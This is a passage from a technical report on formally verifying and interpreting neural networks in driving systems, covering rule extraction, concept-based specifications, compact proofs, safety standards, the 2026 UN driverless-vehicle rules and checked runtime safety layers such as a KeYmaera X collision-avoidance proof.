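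*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the tool that finds such rules. The tool runs the network on many inputs and fits a decision tree that predicts from the activations whether *P* holds. Each path through the tree is a list of thresholds. The tool keeps the paths on which all the training examples agree on whether *P* holds, tests them on new data and can pass them to the verifier Marabou for a proof.

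On a network that reads handwritten digits, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule used the last layer, which has only ten neurons, so there was little left to prove. For a rule about the digit 2 that used the previous layer, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three. Both attempts covered only the ranges of pixel values and activations found in the training images that supported each rule. If a proof fails, the tool shrinks these ranges, eventually to a single image, where a proof always succeeds but covers only that image.

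Rules of this kind can also split a hard proof in two. To show that inputs satisfying *A* lead to outputs satisfying *B*, a verifier can prove that *A* implies σ at a middle layer and that σ implies *B*, so each proof involves only part of the network. The 2019 paper used this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, and found that it reduced the computation. Together, the two proofs give a guarantee as strong as one for the whole network, and nobody has to interpret σ, because *A* is a statement about measured distances and speeds.

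### Rules for pedestrians and centrelines

For camera images, *A* is usually a human concept such as "a pedestrian is present". Feature-guided analysis, a later use of Prophecy, looks for rules that connect activations to such concepts, such as "if these three neurons are below these thresholds, the image contains a centreline". An engineer could then replace the concept in a specification with its rule and pass the new specification to a verifier.

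The original study tried this on TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading, and on YOLOv4-Tiny, which detects objects in driving images. It used 450 labelled runway images and 4,000 labelled driving images. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, list the results on images that the program had not used to find the rules. Precision is the share of images satisfying a rule for which the stated concept is correct, and recall is the share of images with the concept that satisfy the rule:

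| Network | Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Centreline present | 93% | 100% |
| TaxiNet | Centreline absent | 100% | 12% |
| TaxiNet | Shadow present | 100% | 69% |
| TaxiNet | Aircraft on the centreline | 14% | 46% |
| TaxiNet | No skid marks | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Vehicle present | 91% | 59% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian present | 70% | 35% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian absent | 77% | 22% |

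Every rule had 100% precision on the images used to find it. If a verifier proved that a car slows down whenever the "pedestrian present" rule holds, the proof would cover only about a third of the images with a pedestrian. Of the images it covered, 30% would have no pedestrian.

The rules were more useful for finding failures than for proofs. TaxiNet made larger errors on images that the rules labelled as containing shadows or dark skid marks, which gave the developers a reason to collect more such images.

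Formica and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments because neither the code nor Boeing's data was public. They wrote their own version and tested it on handwritten digits and microscope images of lymphoma. Average precision was above 99% on both, but recall was 60% for digits and 46% for lymphoma. A follow-up, *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026), joined several rules for the same concept with "or". Rules from the same tree never overlap, so their recalls add up. Joining rules raised recall by 26 to 31 percentage points and lowered precision by less than one point.

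These results probably overstate what the method could do for a driving controller. The concepts were mostly classes the networks had been trained to recognise, or groups of those classes, so the late layers were bound to represent these concepts. A planner has no comparable training to recognise a closed work zone. The lymphoma test also left out every image on which the network was less than 95% confident.

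Large models also make it easier to find patterns that hold only by chance. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman used Prophecy to look for rules that predict when CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, confuses cars and trucks. With 263,168 activations and fewer than 500 images, Prophecy easily found a rule that was always right on the training images. On new images, only 36% of the cases the rule flagged were mistakes, and it caught 8% of all the mistakes.

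### Specifications in words

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to avoid labelling images for each concept. CLIP converts images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, so captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" give a direction *q* for "metallic". They fitted a linear map from the late activations of an image classifier, ResNet18, to CLIP's lists. The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between the mapped activations *z* and the concept's direction *q*. Their specifications compare these strengths, for example "if the network predicts a truck, wheels must be more strongly present than ears".

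Cosine similarity is not linear, but the comparison is. The condition

*z*·*q*₁ / (‖*z*‖‖*q*₁‖) > *z*·*q*₂ / (‖*z*‖‖*q*₂‖)

has ‖*z*‖ on both sides, where it cancels. The only part of ResNet18 after the chosen layer is also linear, so each check took at most a few seconds. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible even for very large models, but they verified a single linear layer. The specifications also held only in small regions of activations. Three regions had no violations of any specification, but each contained just one point.

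They say that their proofs are sound only if the map to CLIP is accepted as the meaning of the concepts. In one of their examples, ResNet18 mistook a photo of a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when given the photo, but classified it as a ship when given ResNet18's mapped activations. A specification requiring ship-like concepts whenever the network predicts a ship would therefore probably hold for this photo, even though the prediction is wrong.

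A related paper, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), replaces the proofs with statistics on such comparisons and uses them to locate faults and check new inputs.

### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about the whole network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

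The networks turned out to use a simple method. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network then copies the numbers with the most weight. The researchers used different amounts of this knowledge to prove lower limits on accuracy:

| Proof | Knowledge used | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | none | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
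| Cubic | attention, copying and a direct path can be analysed separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | attention depends almost only on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding terms | the same | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof saves work because correctness on a few inputs guarantees correctness on many others. For the input 10, 20, 50, 30, it is enough to check inputs that contain 50, 30 and either 10 or 20, but not both. If the network gets all of those right, it must also get the original input right. The inputs for which this argument fails make up at most 4.7% of the total and include every real error, so they form an outer enclosure of the true failure region, which is 0.08% of the total.

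The shorter proofs are looser because the explanation is incomplete. Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, but the small remainder could change an answer, so a proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose ten leftover terms can each shift a score up or down by 0.1. If their signs are random, the total shift is typically about 0.3, but the worst case is 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network is usually right, but the proof fails. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the leftovers of several matrices multiply, and one worst-case limit was orders of magnitude above the actual error. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

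The approach is far from usable on driving controllers. The transformers had one layer and no ReLU neurons, and the proofs concern average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. But *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can also test explanations, because a more accurate explanation should allow a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that is thought to produce some behaviour by itself. Researchers usually test this on sample inputs, as Motzkus and Bernhard did for driving planners. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses verifiers to prove that a circuit behaves like the full network for every input in a continuous range, or for all values of the other neurons within a given range. Its method can also prove that the circuit is minimal in various senses.

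Someone might propose that the first neuron alone explains the steering network's output, so that *u* = −*x*. The network would match this formula exactly in tests at offsets of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m. But a verifier searching offsets up to 1 m would find that, at 1 m, the one-neuron circuit gives −1 while the full network gives 0.2.

According to the paper, the guarantees are much stronger than those from sampling. Here verification helps interpretability, and the verifier still has trouble with large networks and attention layers. For a planner like GTRS, such proofs would probably be feasible only for small parts of the network.

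### The link between a feature and the world

A proof about a feature applies to the road only if the feature reliably indicates what its name suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) warns that detectors trained on activations find correlations rather than causes and need carefully chosen data. If most right-hand bends in the training images have a crash barrier on the left, the detector may respond to the barrier. The proof would then cover roads with a barrier on the left, whichever way they bend.

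Better data could fix that mistake, but not the more basic problem that the detector and the steering output depend on the same activations. If the early layers encode a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, the detector reports no right-hand bend and the later layers steer left. The car then leaves the road even though the proof is still valid. The detector is therefore likely to miss many of the images on which the network fails, so a small γ is less reassuring than it looks.

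These methods can miss known failures because they skip the layers that fog, glare and unfamiliar markings affect first. For example, the taxiing network that Chakraborty and Bansal studied mistook a side marking for the centreline. A proof about its last layers could establish that it steers towards whatever it represents as the centreline, but the network was already doing that when it left the runway.

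Engineers can test the detector separately by labelling bends from map data and checking how often it misses one. If it misses none of 459 randomly chosen bends, they can be 99% confident that it recognises at least 99% of bends, by the same calculation as in the random-forest method. They can then use the same detector in several proofs about the controller's output. But the bends it misses, up to 1% of the total, may include most of the failures, and a proof that starts at a late layer cannot rule those out.

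## What can a safety case rest on if the network is not verified?

Companies already run driverless cars on public roads without a proof that the networks inside them are safe. They have to justify this another way, usually with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

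A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. "The car is acceptably safe on this motorway" might depend on "the car does not hit the vehicle ahead", which depends on claims about the brakes, the distance sensor and the planner. A proof about the network would support one of these claims. Without that proof, the argument has to rely on tests, on limits to where the car may drive, or on a simpler program that can overrule the network.

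### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by faults, such as a broken chip or a bug in the code. The current edition dates from 2018, but DIN's *Road vehicles* lists a draft revision of one part, and UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast a new edition for 2027, with the software part adapted to machine learning. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard strongly recommends verifying code, but that such checks do not capture how the vehicle behaves. A neural network's weights can steer the car off the road even if the code that runs the network has no bugs.

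ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Most of the failures found in driving networks are of this kind, as when the taxiing network followed a side marking. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that developers of highly automated cars need newer standards in addition to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. One is UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023. According to UL, it prescribes topics that a safety case must address.

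ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, covers machine learning in general and does not focus on the details of methods such as deep neural networks. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes how developers must list the system's known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space where they occur. This is close to a list of failure regions, but it includes only those already found.

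None of the four standards appears to require a formal proof about a neural network, though Hawkins's worked example for ISO/PAS 8800 gives credit for one.

### A safety argument for a stop-sign detector

The example is a network that finds stop signs in camera images. One requirement is that it must detect the sign in 95% of the frames with a stop sign within 80 m. Taken literally, this allows a serious failure region. A detector meets the requirement if it recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never recognises the twentieth, but the car may drive straight past that sign.

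Hawkins turns the requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced boxes. The network must reach this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, but one image of each kind in each combination would require 74,304 images. Some combinations cannot occur, and synthetic images fill some of the gaps.

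For fog, the example uses DeepCert, a tool that provides both test results and formal verification. The selected network met the required score at haze strengths up to 0.5, and the safety argument uses this result as evidence that the detector works in fog. Haze above 0.5 is a known insufficiency, which the developers must report to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Those engineers could keep the car out of thick fog, or reject images that are too hazy and bring the car to a safe state. They would also need evidence of how a haze strength of 0.5 relates to real fog.

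### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system, demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance after release. They must do this "through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials". The list does not include formal proof, but a manufacturer could presumably add one to the safety case.

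A session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers therefore have more freedom to choose their evidence, and the authorities' judgement of it matters more. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), guidance on evidence is still in draft and may be adopted in March 2027.

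The rules exist in two legal forms. One is UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles. It cannot take effect before late January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. The other is a global technical regulation that each country applies through its own rule-making (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In October the US regulator NHTSA (2026) listed safety cases and work-zone operations as potential chapters in a paper for the UN's working group. A chapter on work zones would cover the situations that led to Waymo's recall.

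### A simple layer that can overrule the network

The main alternative to verifying a network is to place a small, checkable program between the network and the brakes. The network proposes a command or a path, and the program allows it only if the car could still avoid a crash afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a safer command. Guan and colleagues expect a practical end-to-end system will probably need such a layer.

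Following another car is the simplest case. A car with speed *v* that brakes at *b* m/s² stops after *v*²/(2*b*) metres. If the controlled car drives at 30 m/s and can rely on braking at 5 m/s², it needs 90 m to stop. The car ahead drives at 25 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², so it can stop in as little as 39 m. If both start braking at the same time, the controlled car needs a gap of more than 90 − 39 = 51 m to avoid a collision.

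It needs a larger gap if it does not brake until the program's next decision, *T* seconds later. With an acceleration *a* in the meantime, it covers *vT* + *aT*²/2 metres before braking and may then be going faster. The total distance it needs to stop is

*v*²/(2*b*) + (1 + *a*/*b*)(*vT* + *aT*²/2).

With *T* = 1 second, holding the speed adds 30 m to the required gap, and accelerating at 2 m/s² adds 1.4 × 31 = 43 m. The minimum gap is therefore 51 m for braking, 81 m for holding the speed and 94 m for accelerating. At a gap of 85 m, the program lets the network brake or hold its speed but blocks acceleration. At 70 m it allows only braking. The program checks only the network's command, so the network can have any number of layers.

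### The KeYmaera X proof

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a condition of this form prevents collisions for a drive of any length. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The model has two cars that share a single straight lane and never reverse or exceed a common speed limit. The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment within fixed limits. The controlled car makes a decision at least once every *T* seconds, and its braking power can vary but never drops below a guaranteed minimum.

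The proof uses induction. It assumes that, at the start, braking is enough to avoid a collision. The program allows a command only if braking will still be enough at the next decision, and brakes if the network's command fails this check. So braking is enough at every later decision, however many there are. Because every step re-establishes the same condition, overestimates do not build up over time as they do when a verifier computes reachable sets. The proof uses symbols instead of particular numbers, so it covers any speed limit, reaction time or minimum braking power. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the main theorem.

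If the other car is behind, the worst case is that it accelerates to the speed limit. The controlled car must then be able to reach the limit itself before the gap closes, so the safe response is to accelerate.

The researchers also used the condition as a specification for neural controllers that choose between braking, holding the speed and accelerating. The networks receive the positions and speeds of nearby cars instead of images. The tool NCubeV searched for all states in which braking could still prevent a collision but the network chose a command that the condition forbids. For the first network, it returned 14,917 failure regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations that started from inputs in these regions produced 538 crashes when the car ahead drove normally, all of which braking could have avoided, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

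One likely reason is that the simulated cars ahead rarely braked hard during training. The researchers therefore trained a second network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made the other cars brake suddenly much more often. It completed 1,000 test drives behind a braking car without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 failure regions, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. The number of regions doesn't show how much of the input set fails, but the network clearly had many failures that didn't appear in the test drives.

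Behind a car making an emergency stop, the first network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives. It never crashed with a checked layer that replaced forbidden commands with braking, or with one that chose the permitted command the network rated highest. All of these drives started in states where braking could prevent a collision, as the theorem requires.

### From the model to a real car

The layer's guarantee holds only if the car behaves as the model assumes. The networks supplied with the case study had a "brake" command that lowered a target speed by one step. When the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command lowered the target to 15 m/s, so the car still sped up. The theorem did not apply to those networks, so Prebet and colleagues trained new ones that controlled the acceleration directly.

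The simulations also produced 221 crashes in which the car had braked fully, although the theorem rules this out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these false crashes, which disappeared with finer steps. A real car could differ from the model in more important ways. For example, the model assumes that braking starts as soon as the command arrives, but if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, a car at 30 m/s would travel another 6 m.

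The program that runs in the car must also match the one in the proof. VeriPhy turns a proved controller into executable code with verified arithmetic, but the tests used a Python version of the layer without those guarantees. Nenchev and colleagues address this problem by checking the deployed code. They compute a set of states from which a car can always remain safe, then verify that one step of the controller cannot take the car out of that set. For neural controllers, they check the surrounding code with one tool and the network with another, such as Marabou. Their checks of cruise and lane-keeping controllers took minutes.

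### Where a checked layer can fail

The condition uses a measured gap. If the sensors report 85 m when the true gap is 75 m, the layer lets the car hold its speed when it should brake. Engineers can add a margin for a known maximum error, but a margin doesn't help if perception fails to detect the vehicle. Perception usually depends on neural networks too. To keep a robotaxi out of a closed work zone, the layer would also need a rule about closures and a reliable way to recognise them, because a rule about following distance doesn't cover that case.

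Assumptions about braking can fail as well. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the minimum gap at which the controlled car can hold its speed rises from 81 to 120 m. If ice reduces the controlled car's braking from 5 to 3 m/s², the minimum becomes 141 m. Always assuming the worst would lead to very large gaps, and the car would have to brake again each time another driver merged into one. Guan and colleagues warn that an overly cautious monitor can make a car freeze or barely progress.

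Stopping can itself cause a crash. Hawkins points out that a car that stops for a nonexistent sign is more likely to be hit from behind. In dense traffic, a car may need to brake because another is close ahead and accelerate because another is close behind. The highway proof avoids this conflict because its model has only one other car.

The layer can also hide a bad planner, as the emergency system did in Motional's cyclist test. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting what triggers the layer, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and rule violations. A high intervention rate means safety depends heavily on the layer and the perception it uses.

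### Could driving be provably safe?

In the LessWrong essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim (2024) argues that engineers could build a car with a provable limit on its risk. The car would run on an operating-system kernel proved free of certain faults, such as deadlocks. Reliability engineering would supply failure rates for the sensors. Checked code would restrict the network to actions allowed by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. A car that follows these rules does not cause accidents if its sensors are correct and other road users behave lawfully, although others may still crash into it.

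The essay responds to critics who doubt that proofs are feasible for systems that operate in the physical world among people. Manheim accepts that a proof applies only to a model of the world. Engineers would assume that Newtonian physics is correct and prove that, if so, the car will not crash in a given situation. He considers such conditional guarantees useful as long as the chance that a condition fails is known and small.

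The highway proof supports part of this proposal, since a checked layer prevented every crash in those tests even with a very poor network. The sceptics have a stronger case on perception. Manheim treats sensor reliability as largely solved, which is reasonable for hardware faults, but a perception network can miss an object even when all the hardware works. Extra sensors help less with these errors because they often share a cause.

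Suppose two sensors each miss one vehicle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same vehicle once in 100 million. But if just 1% of each sensor's misses come from conditions that defeat both, such as dense fog, the joint rate is at least one in a million, about a hundred times as high. A safety case that assumes independence could therefore greatly understate the risk, so engineers would have to measure this overlap.

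The conditions on other road users are also a problem. Manheim later added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing, other illegal acts, and meteors. Engineers can ignore meteors, but pedestrians who cross illegally are part of normal traffic. He is right that no car can prevent every accident caused by others, but careful drivers often allow for other people's mistakes. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft UN rules set the standard at a "competent and careful human driver". A car that merely avoids causing accidents might not meet that standard.

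The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow claims, such as not running into a correctly detected car ahead. A proof that assumes correct perception could remain valid while the car drives past a closure sign it failed to recognise in a construction zone.

### Using partial results as evidence

For end-to-end planners, even such narrow guarantees are rare. In their August 2026 survey, Guan and colleagues found that public evidence of safety is "dominated by benchmark performance rather than deployable safety certificates". Companies may have better evidence that they do not publish, as the survey acknowledges. A benchmark score can support a claim about average performance on particular scenes, but a safety case also has to deal with the scenes where the planner fails. Results from verification and interpretability can contribute in different ways:

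| Result | Use in a safety case | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for one condition, such as fog | Supports a claim about that condition | The verified images represent what the camera records, and the bounded error keeps the car in its lane |
| Counterexample | Disproves a claim that the network always meets its specification | Size of the failure region, and how often cars enter it |
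| Suspicious feature | Suggests a cause of failure and scenes to test | The feature affects decisions in those scenes |
| Warning system | Supports a claim that the car can respond to some failures in time | Missed failures, false alarms and notice in real traffic, and a safe response |

For example, a safety case that cited only the low-sun certificate from the steering study would have missed the drift already present in clear weather.

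After a counterexample, the developers can retrain the network, restrict where the car drives or add a rule to the checked layer. Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier bounds no longer apply to the network in the car. The second highway network is a reason not to assume that retraining has removed a failure region just because new test drives go well.

A warning system can prevent only the failures it catches. The monitor for UniAD catches 73%, so it would reduce the failure rate by less than a factor of four, even if the car responded safely to every warning. Unnecessary stops after false alarms would offset some of this gain.

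A suspicious feature is the weakest evidence of the four because it only gives developers a reason to run a test. If GTRS stopped at every red light in tests on empty roads despite its "car ahead" feature, the safety case could cite those tests as evidence for that situation. If it ran a red light, the developers would have a counterexample and a likely cause to investigate.
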